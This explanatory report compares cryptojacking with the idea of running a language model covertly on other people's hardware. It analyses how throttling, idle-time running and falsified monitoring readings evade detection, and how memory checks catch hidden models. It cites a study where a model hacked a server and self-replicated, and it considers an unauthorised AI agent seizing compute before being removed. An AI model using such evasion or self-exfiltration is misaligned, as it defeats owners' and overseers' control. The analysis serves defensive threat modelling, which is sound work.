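These results don't directly show how often victims would discover a miner. The participants knew that something was borrowing the computer's resources and could stop it with one key, whereas a miner's victim has to suspect malware and then find it. On the other hand, someone who tolerates a slow computer for two minutes may not tolerate it for two months. Current PCs have several cores, so a miner that uses a third of a PC's capacity can leave whole cores free.

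Users don't experience a slowdown from idle-time mining, because it runs while they are away. They may still hear the fan from the next room, or find a warm case or a drained battery. A miner that pauses when the user opens a monitoring tool still slows the computer until then.

### An alarm set at a fixed load

An administrator may set software to raise an alarm when a program uses more than, say, 50% of the processor. A throttled miner can stay below that limit. The administrator can lower the limit, but if it is too low, ordinary programs will also set off the alarm.

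A web miner would have to run extremely slowly to blend in with other pages, because few pages use much of the processor. Musch and colleagues visited a million sites and found that the most demanding function on each used only 0.2% of the processor on average. Searching for functions that used more than 5% over five seconds left them only 3,028 sites to examine further.

Servers are harder to protect in this way because their normal work keeps the processor busy. In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) ran throttled miners beside five common server programs, including the Apache web server and the MySQL database, while test software sent the servers requests. One miner used about as much of the processor as the servers did, and another used less. An alarm sensitive enough to catch the second miner would also have gone off for the servers.

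Park and his colleagues also tested an earlier study's rule, which flags any program using more than 10% of the processor. They used recordings of two groups of real mining malware, one resembling XMRig and the other from a botnet called Sysrv.

| Length of recording | XMRig group caught | Sysrv group caught |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 65% | 64% |
| 60 seconds | 75% | 67% |
| 90 seconds | 81% | 71% |

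They attribute the misses to throttled miners, but throttling may not explain all of them. A Sysrv miner in their experiments also changed its process number every few seconds, which makes it harder to trace processor use to one program.

An alarm can also look for a steady load instead of a high one, because the load from games and graphics programs varies more than the load from mining. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (2024) describes a detector that caught eight of ten mining set-ups on a graphics card. In the two it missed, the load kept changing but never dropped below half. A miner can therefore escape this kind of alarm without giving up most of its income.

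A miner that waits for the user to leave and then runs at full speed would set off a fixed alarm on the first night. An administrator could also set a much lower limit for hours when the machine should be idle. Pausing doesn't help the miner either, because the alarm, like antivirus software, runs all the time.

### A meter that adds up use over time

Musch and his colleagues recognised that a fixed limit misses slow miners and raises false alarms about pages that briefly need a lot of computing. They proposed giving each browser tab a budget of CPU minutes instead. Once a tab used up its budget, the browser could slow the tab's scripts or warn the user. They did not build such a browser or say how large the budget should be.

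Suppose that the budget is 10 CPU minutes, where one CPU minute is one core working for one minute. On a four-core computer, a miner at full speed uses 4 CPU minutes per minute and exhausts the budget in 2.5 minutes. A miner at 20% load uses 0.8 CPU minutes per minute and lasts 12.5 minutes. In general, a miner at load *u* on a machine with *N* cores exhausts a budget of *B* CPU minutes after

*B* / (*N* × *u*) minutes.

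When the warning appears, the tab has done *B* CPU minutes of work, whatever its load. Throttling delays the warning but doesn't let the tab mine more before it appears.

The delay still matters on the web, where visits are short. During an average visit of three minutes, the 20% miner would use only 2.4 of its 10 CPU minutes, so the browser would never show a warning. The full-speed miner would use all 10 half a minute before the visitor left. On ianimes.co, one of the mining sites that Musch and his colleagues studied, visits lasted 13 minutes on average, so even the 20% miner would use all 10 just before the visit ended.

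A smaller budget would catch the slow miner sooner, but would also interrupt legitimate pages. An hour-long video call that keeps half a core busy uses 30 CPU minutes. If the browser allowed every tab that much, the 20% miner could run for 37.5 minutes. The browser would also need a rule for renewing the budget. With 10 new CPU minutes every hour, a miner on the four-core machine could run at about 4% load indefinitely, and a faster miner would earn no more over the hour.

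CPU minutes are also an imperfect measure of mining. On the two-core laptop chip in the earlier example, one thread did 59% of the work of all four. If the browser counted each thread's running time, a miner could increase its total work by running only one thread, which would get 2.4 times as many guesses as four threads from the same budget.

The same reasoning applies to installed miners. A miner using 20% of an eight-core server adds about 38 core-hours of work a day, and a meter that totals each program's CPU use will show this however evenly the miner spreads the work. Shifting the work to night doesn't reduce the total, and pausing during occasional inspections reduces it only slightly.

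A household's electricity meter also adds up use over time, but only for all devices combined. If a miner draws an extra 36 watts, as in the tests by Papadopoulos and colleagues, eight hours of mining every night would add about 8.6 kilowatt-hours a month. That is less than 3% of the total for a household that uses 300, and extra heating on a few cold evenings could easily hide the difference.

### A detector that recognises the computation

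A throttled miner calculates fewer hashes, but it must still use the same hash function, because the pool rejects anything else. *Dynamic Graph-based Fingerprinting of In-browser Cryptomining* (2025) points out that miners can distort measurements of processor use by throttling or by doing other work at the same time. A detector that recognises the calculation, or the way a program carries it out, is harder to evade.

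Park and his colleagues compared three detectors on miners that used between 12.5% and 75% of the processor. One monitored processor use over time. The other two, including their own CryptoGuard, monitored system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system, for example to open a file. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of miners caught with the share of alarms that were correct, and a perfect detector scores 100%.

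| Detector | 12.5% load | 25% load | 50% load | 75% load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier detector using processor use | 33.3% | 33.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Earlier detector using system calls | 90.9% | 90.2% | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| CryptoGuard | 98.2% | 97.7% | 98.3% | 98.1% |

The first detector fails abruptly between 50% and 25% load. Its score of 33.3% may mean that it caught no slow miners at all. In a test with equal numbers of miners and harmless programs, a detector that called everything harmless would get exactly this score if the researchers averaged the F1 scores for the two groups.

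Throttling made almost no difference to the two detectors that used system calls. This may be partly because a miner has to make system calls to throttle itself. Park and his colleagues found that XMRig and similar miners often made the call that hands the processor to other programs. They say this keeps the miner's processor use low.

The high scores apply to miners that the detector was trained on. Park and his colleagues trained CryptoGuard's first stage, which looks for suspicious machines, on the first 168 seconds of the recordings and tested it on the last 90. A new kind of miner might be harder to detect. They also rebuilt the two earlier detectors from published descriptions, so the originals might have performed differently.

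Another approach is to count the processor instructions that hash functions use most. Lachtar, Abu Elkhail and colleagues, in *A Cross-stack Approach Towards Defending Against Cryptojacking*, modelled a processor that counts three types of instruction and raises an alarm if a program exceeds 2.5 billion of them per minute. This rule caught all the Monero and Zcash mining they tested, with false alarms in under 2% of cases, all from programs that did nothing but hash or encrypt data. Lachtar and her colleagues say these rates hold even when an attacker throttles the miner by more than 50%.

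By their figures, the Monero miner executed 342 billion of these instructions in an hour, or 5.7 billion per minute. To stay below the limit and avoid the alarm, it would have to slow to about 44% of full speed, which would cut its operator's income by more than half.

The defender could also set the limit much lower. Among the ordinary applications, Ramme, an Instagram client, executed the most of these instructions, at 5.3 billion in an hour. A miner would have to run at about 1.5% of full speed to match that count. In the earlier model of load and discovery, a miner that slow would yield only 3 days' worth of full-speed mining per machine, compared with 20 for a miner running at full speed. But a lower limit would raise more false alarms about programs that encrypt or check large files.

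Throttling also does little to hide a miner's network traffic. *A Lightweight IoT Cryptojacking Detection* describes tests of a web miner at three throttle settings on a Raspberry Pi, a small, cheap computer.

| Setting | Packets per second | Average packet size |
|---|---|---|
| Stealthy | 0.3 | 146 bytes |
| Robust | 0.2 | 141 bytes |
| Aggressive | 0.4 | 145 bytes |

The traffic hardly changed, probably because much of it consisted of regular messages that kept the connection open. Software that used only the timing and size of packets distinguished mining from ordinary traffic with 99% accuracy in a test that combined several devices and settings. But the ordinary traffic in that test was much busier than the mining traffic, with at least 71 packets per second. Mining would be harder to detect in a home where someone browses the web on the same computer.

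A miner that waits for idle hours gives these detectors more to recognise, because it then runs for hours without interruption. CryptoGuard produces a result about 85 seconds after monitoring starts, so an idle period as short as a lunch break would give it enough time.

### When the machine's own readings are false

Most alarms, meters and detectors depend on the infected machine's measurements of itself, which malware with full control of the machine can falsify. The Hacker News reports that SANSAR, malware discovered in late 2026, hid its use of graphics cards by making monitoring tools show false readings.

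A miner can falsify a reading without mining any less. If every available instrument shows an idle graphics card, the operator has less reason to throttle the miner or wait for the user to leave. The detection rates above don't cover this case, because Park et al. and Lachtar et al. assume the miner has not gained extra privileges on the machine.

Malware on the machine can't change the readings of a power meter at the wall socket, a thermometer in the server room or network equipment elsewhere in the building. If the monitoring tool shows an idle graphics card while the socket meter shows several hundred watts more than usual, the owner has good reason to distrust the tool.

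## What does running a language model need that mining does not?

A miner loses almost no work when interrupted, because each guess it makes is independent of the others. Inference (running a trained AI model to produce output) can use the same graphics cards, but it takes longer to start, usually occupies far more memory, and must rebuild more after an interruption.

### From prompt to answer

A language model works with tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of an English word. The model consists mostly of weights, or parameters, the billions of numbers that its developers adjusted during training. To get an answer from it, a computer goes through three steps:

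1. It loads the weights from a disk or a network into memory, usually that of an accelerator, a chip (most often a GPU) built for many parallel calculations.
2. It processes the prompt. The whole prompt is available from the start, so the accelerator can work on many of its tokens at once. This step produces the first token of the answer.
3. It generates the rest of the answer one token at a time. Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so the accelerator can't start on the hundredth before it has finished the ninety-ninth.

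For every token in the prompt and the answer, the model computes intermediate results that it needs again for each later token. The software keeps them in a store called the KV cache (short for "keys" and "values") to avoid recomputing them each time. Miao, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *SpotServe*, approximate the total time for an answer of *n* tokens as

*t*(prompt) + *n* × *t*(one token).

The cache keeps the time per token nearly constant, but it grows as the text gets longer. In *Inference for Reasoning Models*, Verma (2026) loaded Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, onto an H100 data-centre GPU and let the software use 60% of the card's memory. The space left after loading the weights could hold the cache for 221,056 tokens, enough for 13 texts of 16,000 tokens each. The cache therefore takes roughly 0.15 MB per token, or 2.4 GB per text.

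Some newer models need less memory for context. Qwen3.5-9B, which replaces the growing cache in many of its layers with a fixed-size store, had room for 841,632 tokens in the same test. But it processed 8,000-token prompts more slowly, at 35,000 tokens a second compared with 93,000 for Qwen3-8B.

Mining has no equivalent of a language model's prompt or growing cache. Monero's RandomX uses a table of about 2 GB in its fast mode, but the table is the same for every guess and a miner can rebuild it in seconds. If a program running a language model stops and frees its memory, the computer has to reload the weights and rebuild the cache before it can generate another token.

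### Speed and memory

An accelerator usually processes a prompt as fast as it can calculate, whereas its speed in generating an answer depends mostly on how fast it can read its own memory. Qiao, Anzai and colleagues (2024), in *ConServe*, explain that it has to read the model's weights for every step of generation, while each step involves relatively little calculation. The highest possible speed for a single stream of text is therefore

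tokens per second = memory read per second / weights read per token.

A "dense" model uses all of its weights for every token. If the weights take up 40 GB, an accelerator that can hold the model and reads 1 TB a second from memory can generate at most 1,000 / 40 = 25 tokens a second for one stream. Cache reads and other overheads lower this somewhat.

If the software runs the model only 20% of the time, the limit falls to 5 tokens a second, which is still about as fast as most people read. A miner under the same cap would also keep about a fifth of its output. But the cap doesn't reduce the memory that inference uses. The 40 GB of weights stay in the accelerator's memory during the pauses, because generating each token requires all of them.

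The computer could instead keep the weights in its main memory and send them to the accelerator, layer by layer, for every token. This frees most of the accelerator's memory but makes generation far slower. In *Petals*, Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues (2022) calculate that BLOOM, an open-weight model with 176 billion parameters, would need at least 5.5 seconds per token this way, or 22 seconds if the weights came from a fast disk. The first figure is 176 GB of weights divided by a connection speed of 32 GB a second. Over the same connection, the 40 GB model would take 1.25 seconds per token, about 31 times as long as when its weights stay on the accelerator.

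An accelerator produces much more text in total when it runs many streams together, because they can share each reading of the weights. Borzunov and his colleagues ran BLOOM on eight A100 GPUs and measured 4.2 tokens a second for one stream and 101 for 32 streams combined. The total was 24 times as high, although each stream ran a quarter slower. Each stream also needs its own cache, so memory limits how many can run together.

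### Models that use only some of their weights

Many current models use a design called mixture of experts. Large parts of the model are split into separate blocks, the experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token. If the 40 GB model had this design and used a tenth of its weights per token, the accelerator would read only 4 GB each time. The limit for one stream would then rise from 25 to 250 tokens a second, or from 5 to 50 under the 20% cap. The model would still occupy 40 GB, because the router may pick different experts for the next token.

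Verma compared Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that has 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion per token, with the dense Qwen3-4B. The two scored almost the same on school mathematics problems. The mixture-of-experts model used about 70 GB of GPU memory and the dense model 17 GB, including memory the software reserved for itself.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was also slower, at 4,618 tokens a second compared with 12,767, although it uses fewer weights per token. These speeds are totals across many simultaneous requests, which probably explains the result. When the accelerator processes many texts together, they use different experts, so it has to read most of the model's weights anyway. The design's speed advantage is greatest when the accelerator generates one text at a time.

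### How large are current models?

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. It is among the most capable open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* reports a score of 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, compared with 58.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Moonshot AI made the model by further training Kimi K3, released in July, and both have 2.8 trillion parameters.

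Hyperstack, a company that rents out GPUs, downloaded K3 and found that it takes up 1,561 GB, even with most weights stored in 4 bits each. Holding the weights alone would take about 65 gaming graphics cards with 24 GB each. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), a guide by the developers of a popular program for running language models, recommends eight of Nvidia's B300 accelerators, which can barely hold the model, or at least 16 of the older B200. Hyperstack's test setup cost $64 an hour at the company's discounted rate.

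K3 runs faster than its size suggests because it uses only 16 of its 896 experts, or 104 billion parameters in all, for each token. At 4 bits each, these parameters take up 52 GB, not much more than the dense model in the example. Running K3 on 16 accelerators, vLLM generated 118 tokens a second for a single user.

A second, smaller model raised this to 370 by predicting several tokens ahead, so that K3 could check them all in one pass. When a prediction is correct, reading the weights once yields more than one token, so this method can exceed the limit in the formula. The smaller model needs its own memory.

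At the other end of the range, Ars Technica's *Google's new Gemma 4 12B model* (2026) describes a model that Google designed for laptops with 16 GB of memory. It is much weaker than K3.1 Pro. Its 12 billion parameters would take 24 GB at the usual 16 bits each, so they have to be compressed to fit. At 4 bits each, they take about 6 GB. If the laptop's memory delivers 100 GB a second, the model can generate at most about 17 tokens a second.

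### How long a gap is worth using?

A language model produces nothing while its weights are loading. At 2 GB a second, the 40 GB model would take 20 seconds to load, which is a third of a one-minute gap in the machine's other work. The next table shows the share of a gap lost to loading at this speed for three models.

| Length of gap | Gemma 4 12B at 4 bits (6 GB, 3 seconds) | Example model (40 GB, 20 seconds) | Kimi K3 (1,561 GB, 13 minutes) |
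|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 5% | 33% | Gap too short |
| 10 minutes | 0.5% | 3.3% | Gap too short |
| 1 hour | 0.1% | 0.6% | 22% |
| 8 hours | 0.01% | 0.07% | 2.7% |

Loading the model takes up little of a whole night, even for K3. During the day, when people leave their machines for a few minutes at a time, loading can take up a small part of each gap or all of it, depending on the model.

A large server can load a model faster than 2 GB a second, but starting the model also involves preparing the software. Miao and colleagues report that a model with 120 billion parameters took more than two minutes just to load from storage on Amazon's cloud. *ModelLess* (2026), which describes a system for sharing GPUs between models, gives 244 to 277 seconds for reloading and warming up the open-weight model GLM-5.2. That would take up more than 40% of a ten-minute gap before the model produced anything.

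### Does inference need uninterrupted access?

Despite these difficulties, engineers have good reason to test whether inference is practical on machines that can be interrupted. Cloud companies sell their spare capacity as "spot instances" for up to 90% less than the normal price, on condition that they can take the machines back at any time.

SpotServe, a system that Miao and colleagues built, runs large models on cloud machines that the provider can reclaim at short notice. Losing a machine is most disruptive when a model is spread over several GPUs, because losing one GPU stops all the others. When the provider announces that it will reclaim a machine, SpotServe redivides the model among the remaining machines so that each GPU keeps as many as possible of the weights it already holds. It also moves the cache so that answers can continue from the last finished token. The warning may come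 only 30 seconds ahead, while starting a replacement machine took about two minutes in their tests.

SpotServe cut the cost of inference by up to 54% compared with using only regular machines. It reduced the delay for the slowest 1% of requests by a factor of 2.4 to 9.1 compared with earlier inference systems. So inference can be worthwhile even when it is interrupted, provided the system gets a warning and has other machines to move to.

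*ShuntServe* (2026) takes a simpler approach and keeps the text instead of the cache. A new group of machines rebuilds the cache by processing the prompt and the unfinished answer together. Copying the cache would mean starting a new machine and finishing the transfer within the warning period, and a second interruption during the copying would waste the effort.

Rebuilding the cache is much faster than generating the text again, because the model can process all of the existing tokens in parallel. If the accelerator in the 40 GB example processes 2,500 tokens of existing text a second, it can rebuild the cache for a 10,000-token answer in 4 seconds. Generating that answer took at least 400 seconds. Reloading the weights takes 20 seconds.

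*Towards Multi-Model LLM Schedulers* (2026) measures the delay caused by giving up a GPU and getting it back. While a model was generating 7,000 tokens, the software saved its cache to main memory and removed its weights from the GPU. Another model used the GPU to generate 500 tokens, then the first model returned and continued. The delay was nearly the same whether the interruption came early or late in the answer, probably because the weights are much larger than the cache. At 0.15 MB per token, the cache for 7,000 tokens is about 1 GB, while a model with 8 billion parameters has 16 GB of weights at 16 bits each.

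The cache matters more when answers are very long. *Making Preemption Productive in Long-Output LLM Serving* (2026) examines servers whose memory fills up as models write long chains of reasoning. The server then has to interrupt some requests and either save their caches or recompute them later. A request that has just resumed may soon be interrupted again, so frequent interruptions can use up time without much progress on the answer.

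ConServe uses far shorter gaps. Qiao and colleagues found that an H100 running the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 was more than 70% idle at a moderate load, because its operator has to keep enough capacity for sudden peaks. They filled the idle time with batch work that nobody was waiting for, such as summarising documents.

In a simple version of this idea, a large batch could delay a user's request by almost a second, and when memory ran short, the GPU spent up to 69% of its time recomputing or moving caches. ConServe can interrupt batch work within a few milliseconds, between two layers of the model. It also saves the cache for each new token as soon as the model generates it, so little is left to save when an interruption comes. On average, compared with other leading systems, it did 2.2 times as much work and reduced the longest delays for users by a factor of 2.9.

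ConServe can use gaps of milliseconds because the model never leaves the GPU. The batch work uses the same copy of the weights that the operator has already loaded to serve users' requests. On a machine that isn't already running the model, somebody has to load it first and keep it in memory.

Inference can therefore tolerate interruptions if the weights can stay in memory between idle periods, or if the idle periods are long compared with the loading time. Advance warning of an interruption also helps. *Efficiently Executing High-throughput Lightweight LLM Inference Applications on Heterogeneous Opportunistic GPU Clusters* (2025) points out that earlier systems for spot instances depend on such a warning. The owner of an office PC gives none before using it again. But if another computer holds a copy of the text so far, which is tiny, the only loss from a sudden stop is the time needed to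 reload the weights and rebuild the cache.

### Splitting a model across many machines

A model that is too large for one computer can run on several that each hold part of it. Borzunov and colleagues built Petals to do this with GPUs that volunteers share over the internet. Each volunteer's server holds a few consecutive layers of the model. For every token, the servers run their layers one after another, and the user's computer picks the next token from the final result.

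BLOOM takes up 352 GB at 16 bits per parameter, enough to fill 44 servers with 8 GB of GPU memory each. Storing the weights at 8 bits halves this to 22 servers, with little effect on the quality of the answers. If a server disappears, the user's computer finds a replacement and sends it all the data the old one had received from the user's computer, so the new server can rebuild its part of the cache.

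Borzunov and his colleagues tested the system on 14 volunteer and university servers in Europe and North America, and on 12 simulated servers with different network connections. The table shows the speed of generating one text, at one token per step, and of processing 64 existing texts in parallel.

| Servers and network | Generating one text | Processing 64 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 12 simulated, 1 Gbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 1.24 steps per second | 180 tokens per second |
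| 12 simulated, 100 Mbit/s, delay under 5 ms | 1.24 | 67 |
| 12 simulated, 100 Mbit/s, delay of 100 ms | 0.57 | 44 |
| 14 real | 0.83 | 179 |

Cutting the network's capacity to a tenth made no difference to generation speed, because the servers exchange little data for a single token. Raising the round-trip delay to 100 milliseconds increased the time per step from 0.81 to 1.75 seconds, or about 0.08 seconds for each of the 12 servers. In another test with only three servers, the same change added about 0.07 seconds per server. The time lost to network delay therefore grows roughly in proportion to the number of servers.

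When the model processed 64 texts at once, the lower capacity cut its speed by almost two thirds, because 64 texts involve much more data. The longer delay then cut the remaining speed by a third.

On the real servers, Petals still ran more than four times as fast as the best speed Borzunov and his colleagues calculated for a single A100 reading the weights from main memory. But at 0.83 tokens a second, an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 20 minutes. A model the size of Kimi K3, spread over 65 gaming cards in home computers with a delay of 0.08 seconds each, would spend about 5 seconds per token on the network alone, or nearly an hour and a half on 1,000 tokens. Mining pools don't have this problem, because no computer has to wait for another's result.

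### Batch jobs and long chains

How much these delays matter depends on the kind of work. Suppose someone wants a 500-token summary of each of 200 documents. At 25 tokens a second, a single stream would take 67 minutes to write all 100,000 tokens. No summary depends on another, so the 40 GB model can write several at once. If eight streams speed up the work as much as they did for BLOOM, the job takes about 9 minutes.

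The work also divides easily among machines. Twenty computers that each hold the model and run it 20% of the time would finish in about 17 minutes, even if each wrote only one summary at a time. If one stops, another can redo its unfinished summary. Many customers accept delays for such work. Qiao and colleagues mention that OpenAI and Anthropic charge less for batches of requests that can take up to 24 hours.

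Now suppose an AI agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps and uses tools such as a web browser, generates the same 100,000 tokens in 200 steps of 500. If each step depends on the result of the one before, the agent can't work on several at once. At full speed, generation again takes 67 minutes. Under a 20% cap it takes 5.6 hours, and adding 19 computers with their own copies of the model doesn't make it faster. At the speed of Petals on real servers, it would take about a day and a half.

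Every pause also adds to the time an agent needs. According to vLLM, an agent often waits for a tool between steps, and the next step usually begins with the whole history of the task. If the cache is still in memory, the model has to process only what is new. But if the machine freed its memory during each wait, it would have to spend 20 seconds reloading the weights and then rebuild a cache that grows with every step. At 2,500 tokens a second, rebuilding would take 0.2 seconds after the first step and 40 seconds after the last. Over all 200 steps, reloading and rebuilding would add about 2.2 hours to the 67 minutes of generation.

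Even this is optimistic, because processing slows down as the text grows. Qiao and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B took 51 milliseconds to process 2,048 tokens at the start of a request, and more than twice as long when 40,000 tokens came before them.

A few long interruptions do less harm than many short ones. If the agent loses its machine only twice during the task, reloading the weights and rebuilding the cache takes at most two minutes in total, plus any wait for a free machine. That wait is acceptable if the task has no deadline. Many tasks combine parallel and sequential work. A programming agent can try ten possible repairs on ten machines at the same time, but it needs the results before it can decide what to do next.

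## Could hidden AI inference run slowly or only at idle times?

Someone who ran a language model secretly on other people's hardware could limit its speed or run it only at night, as some miners do. There are four reasons to expect a poorer return than from mining:

1. Almost any computer can mine Monero, but a capable model needs an accelerator with a lot of memory, and few machines have one.
2. Accelerators are expensive, so their owners keep track of who uses them.
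3. A slowed or paused model still takes up memory, so restraint hides less of it.
4. The work of slow miners adds up, but no number of slow machines can speed up a single chain of reasoning.

How far each reason holds depends on the size of the model, the kind of machine and how long the work can wait.

### Which machines could hold a model?

Very few machines can run the largest models, such as Kimi K3, which needs at least eight data-centre accelerators.

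Smaller models, such as the 6 GB version of Gemma 4 12B, fit in the graphics memory of ordinary gaming PCs. Valve surveys the hardware of customers of its online game store, Steam. In July 2026, 51% of the PCs surveyed had at least 10 GB of graphics memory, according to tbreak's *Steam Hardware Survey*. The most common amounts were 16 GB (25.9%) and 8 GB (25.3%). TechRadar reports that 36% had 16 GB or more and 47% had 8 GB or less.

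The figure for 16 GB may be too high. It was 6.8% in August 2025, and gamers don't normally replace their cards that quickly. HotHardware suspects a quirk in Steam's survey method, because the most common card is still the RTX 3060, a 12 GB model that is two generations old. The survey also covers only gamers, and most office PCs have no separate graphics card.

A model that fits in a gaming PC can still do harm. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. In a third of the attempts it did not refuse, the model broke into a test server and installed a working copy of itself there. It ran on an A100 accelerator with 80 GB of memory. Compressed to 4 bits per parameter, its weights would take up about 13.5 GB, which a 16 GB graphics card could just hold, though the compression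 might make the model less capable.

Scarcity is therefore a serious obstacle for someone who wants a model like Kimi K3, but a minor one for someone who needs only a model a hundredth of its size.

### How busy are the accelerators in data centres?

Larger models need data-centre accelerators, and many of these appear to have spare capacity. Estimates of how much their owners use them range from 5% to 85%, largely because the estimates measure different things.

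For *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) took readings from a university research cluster ten times a second. Boston University (2026) publishes quarterly figures for its own GPUs. The lowest estimate is from Cast AI, which sells cluster automation software and so has an interest in drawing attention to waste. TechNewsWorld reports Cast AI's results in *FOMO Driving GPU Overbuying, 95% of Capacity Idle*. The highest estimate is from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, as cited by the Uptime Institute.

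| Machines | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| University cluster of 319 GPUs, ten days in autumn 2024 | Processing units at work | 29% |
| | Memory in use | 16% |
| Boston University, July to September 2026 | Capacity that researchers reserved | 60% |
| | Reserved hours that they used | 54% |
| | Memory in use | 35% |
| Cast AI's sample of 23,000 clusters, 2026 | Average GPU use | 5% |
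| GPU servers in general, Berkeley estimate | Time spent on useful work | 75–85% |

A GPU that runs one small program all day is fully busy when use is measured by time, but almost unused when it is measured by the share of the chip at work. Sheinberg and colleagues show that Nvidia's standard monitoring command can report 100% use when a program occupies just one of an A100's 108 processing units.

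Utilization also varies widely between owners, which an average doesn't show. TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* mentions one organisation in Cast AI's report that used 49% of its H200 accelerators' capacity. But the two university clusters used only about a third of theirs, and neither university was selling anything. It seems safe to conclude that a lot of capacity goes unused.

Unused capacity is not necessarily available for hidden inference. The cluster that Sheinberg and colleagues studied was short of GPUs even though most of its computing power went unused, because each job got a whole GPU to itself. Half of the single-GPU jobs waited nearly two hours or longer, and half of the multi-GPU jobs waited two days or longer. When people wait days for GPUs, somebody is likely to ask why one is missing from the pool.

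Idle GPUs may also be hard to use together. *Ineffective Occupancy in Heterogeneous GPU Clusters* (2026) cites a study that found many idle GPUs in records from the Chinese company Alibaba, but they were scattered across many machines or reserved by users. That is an obstacle to running a model that needs 16 accelerators side by side, but not one that needs a single GPU.

Much of the idle time also comes in very short pieces. In *The Energy Cost of Execution-Idle in GPU Clusters*, Lei, Fernandez and colleagues (2026) recorded 756 GPUs every second for 31 days. In jobs that lasted at least two hours, the GPUs had a program loaded but did almost nothing for 15% of the time, and had no program loaded for another 24%. Even excluding pauses shorter than 5 seconds, half of the pauses with a program loaded lasted 9 seconds or less, and 90% lasted 44 seconds or less.

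In the previous section's example, a 40 GB model took 20 seconds to load. More than half of these pauses would end before it produced a word, so only a model that stayed in memory could use them.

### What does a paused model leave behind?

Most GPUs have room for a second program. In the university cluster, three quarters of the jobs on a single GPU never used more than a fifth of its memory, and most of the GPUs had 80 GB. A 40 GB model would have fitted beside those jobs, but it would have more than tripled the memory in use, however slowly it ran and even while it was paused.

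A paused model still uses electricity. Lei and colleagues found that an L40S, a data-centre GPU, drew about 35 watts when empty and 110 watts when it held an idle program. The power did not return to the lower level even when they extended the pause to 34 minutes. At that rate, keeping a model loaded for a month without answering a single prompt would use 54 kilowatt-hours more than leaving the card empty.

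A miner can avoid both traces by shutting down completely whenever it pauses. This is practical for a language model only if it pauses rarely, because the model has to be reloaded each time.

Owners who check for unexplained memory use can find a slow model as easily as a fast one, so in the yield model these checks add to *a*, the part of the discovery risk that doesn't depend on load. The next table keeps the earlier numbers (*a* = 0.5% and *b* = 4.5% per day, *n* = 2) and adds the risk from memory checks.

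| Added risk from memory checks | Best load | Yield at best load | Yield at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33% | 33.3 full-speed days | 20.0 |
| 2% per day | 75% | 14.9 | 14.3 |
| 5% per day | 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 |

If a check has a 2% chance of finding the model each day, running at the best load produces only 4% more work than running at full speed. If the chance is 5%, the advantage disappears. These numbers are illustrative, but whatever the exact figures, a thief gains less by slowing down when owners rely more on signs that don't vary with speed.

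A report by the security company Mandiant, cited by Air and colleagues, suggests that *a* could be high in companies. It gives a median of 10 days before an organisation detects an intrusion, or about 7% per day if the risk is constant. If most of this risk doesn't depend on how busy a GPU is, running at full speed is best in the model. However, the median covers all kinds of intrusions, including some, such as ransomware, that are deliberately made obvious to the victim.

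The owner of a home PC, by contrast, has no list of authorised jobs to compare with the memory reading, and is more likely to notice a stuttering game or a noisy fan. A 6 GB model on an 8 GB card would leave only 2 GB for the cache and everything on the screen, so it would be hard to keep loaded while someone played a game. But a model this small loads within seconds, so it could run only while the owner sleeps, provided the PC stays on. Its drawbacks and risks would then be close to those of idle-time mining.

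### When can the work wait?

Suppose a task requires a model to generate a million tokens, each depending on the ones before, and the model generates 25 tokens a second at full speed. The task then takes 40,000 seconds, or about 11 hours. If the model is capped at 20% of that speed, the task takes about 56 hours.

If the model runs at full speed for eight hours a night, it generates 720,000 tokens on the first night and the remaining 280,000 in just over three hours of the second. The job finishes 27 hours after it starts, less than half the time it takes under the cap. The nightly schedule has a higher average load, at 33% compared with 20%.

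The example leaves out the size of the cache. Verma's test implied 0.15 MB per token for an 8-billion-parameter model. A million tokens would need 150 GB at that rate, so the software would have to drop or summarise older text as it ran. Doing this would also limit how much it has to rebuild on the second night.

If the result is due in *D* hours, the average load has to be at least 11.1 / *D*.

| Time allowed | Lowest average load that finishes in time |
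|---|---|
| 12 hours | 93% |
| 24 hours | 46% |
| 48 hours | 23% |
| 1 week | 7% |

The thief can choose almost any speed if the result can wait a week, but can hardly slow down at all if it has to be ready in half a day.

Many tasks have no urgent deadline. Translating an archive or searching for a mathematical proof is worth nearly as much if it takes a few days longer. Delay matters when someone is waiting for an answer, as in a conversation, or when someone else could interfere in the meantime. For example, an AI agent that has broken into a company's network has to act before the company's security staff remove it.

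Over longer periods, progress in AI also favours running fast. A job that would take a throttled model six months may be quicker to do with a better model that comes out halfway through. Falling mining rewards have the same effect in the yield model.

If several tasks of this size are waiting, the yield determines how many a machine completes. With the original numbers and no memory checks, a machine at full speed would finish about 43 of them in its average lifetime of 20 days. At one-third speed, it would last 100 days on average and finish about 72, but only 14 of those in the first 20 days. Running slowly therefore gets more work from each machine, but an operator who needs the results soon would do better at full speed.

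### What is the work worth?

The Bitcoin-mining botnets described earlier earned about a cent per machine per day, but AI output could be worth far more. A rented A100 costs $1 to $2 an hour, according to Air and colleagues, or $24 to $48 a day. This overstates the difference, because an A100 is much more powerful than the PCs in those botnets.

A thief who could rent the A100 would also save only the rental price, $11 to $22 for the million tokens, however valuable the result. A criminal who can rent therefore has little reason to break into a data centre. Hidden inference makes more sense for someone who can't rent, perhaps because providers check customers' identities, or for an AI agent acting without anyone's permission and without money.

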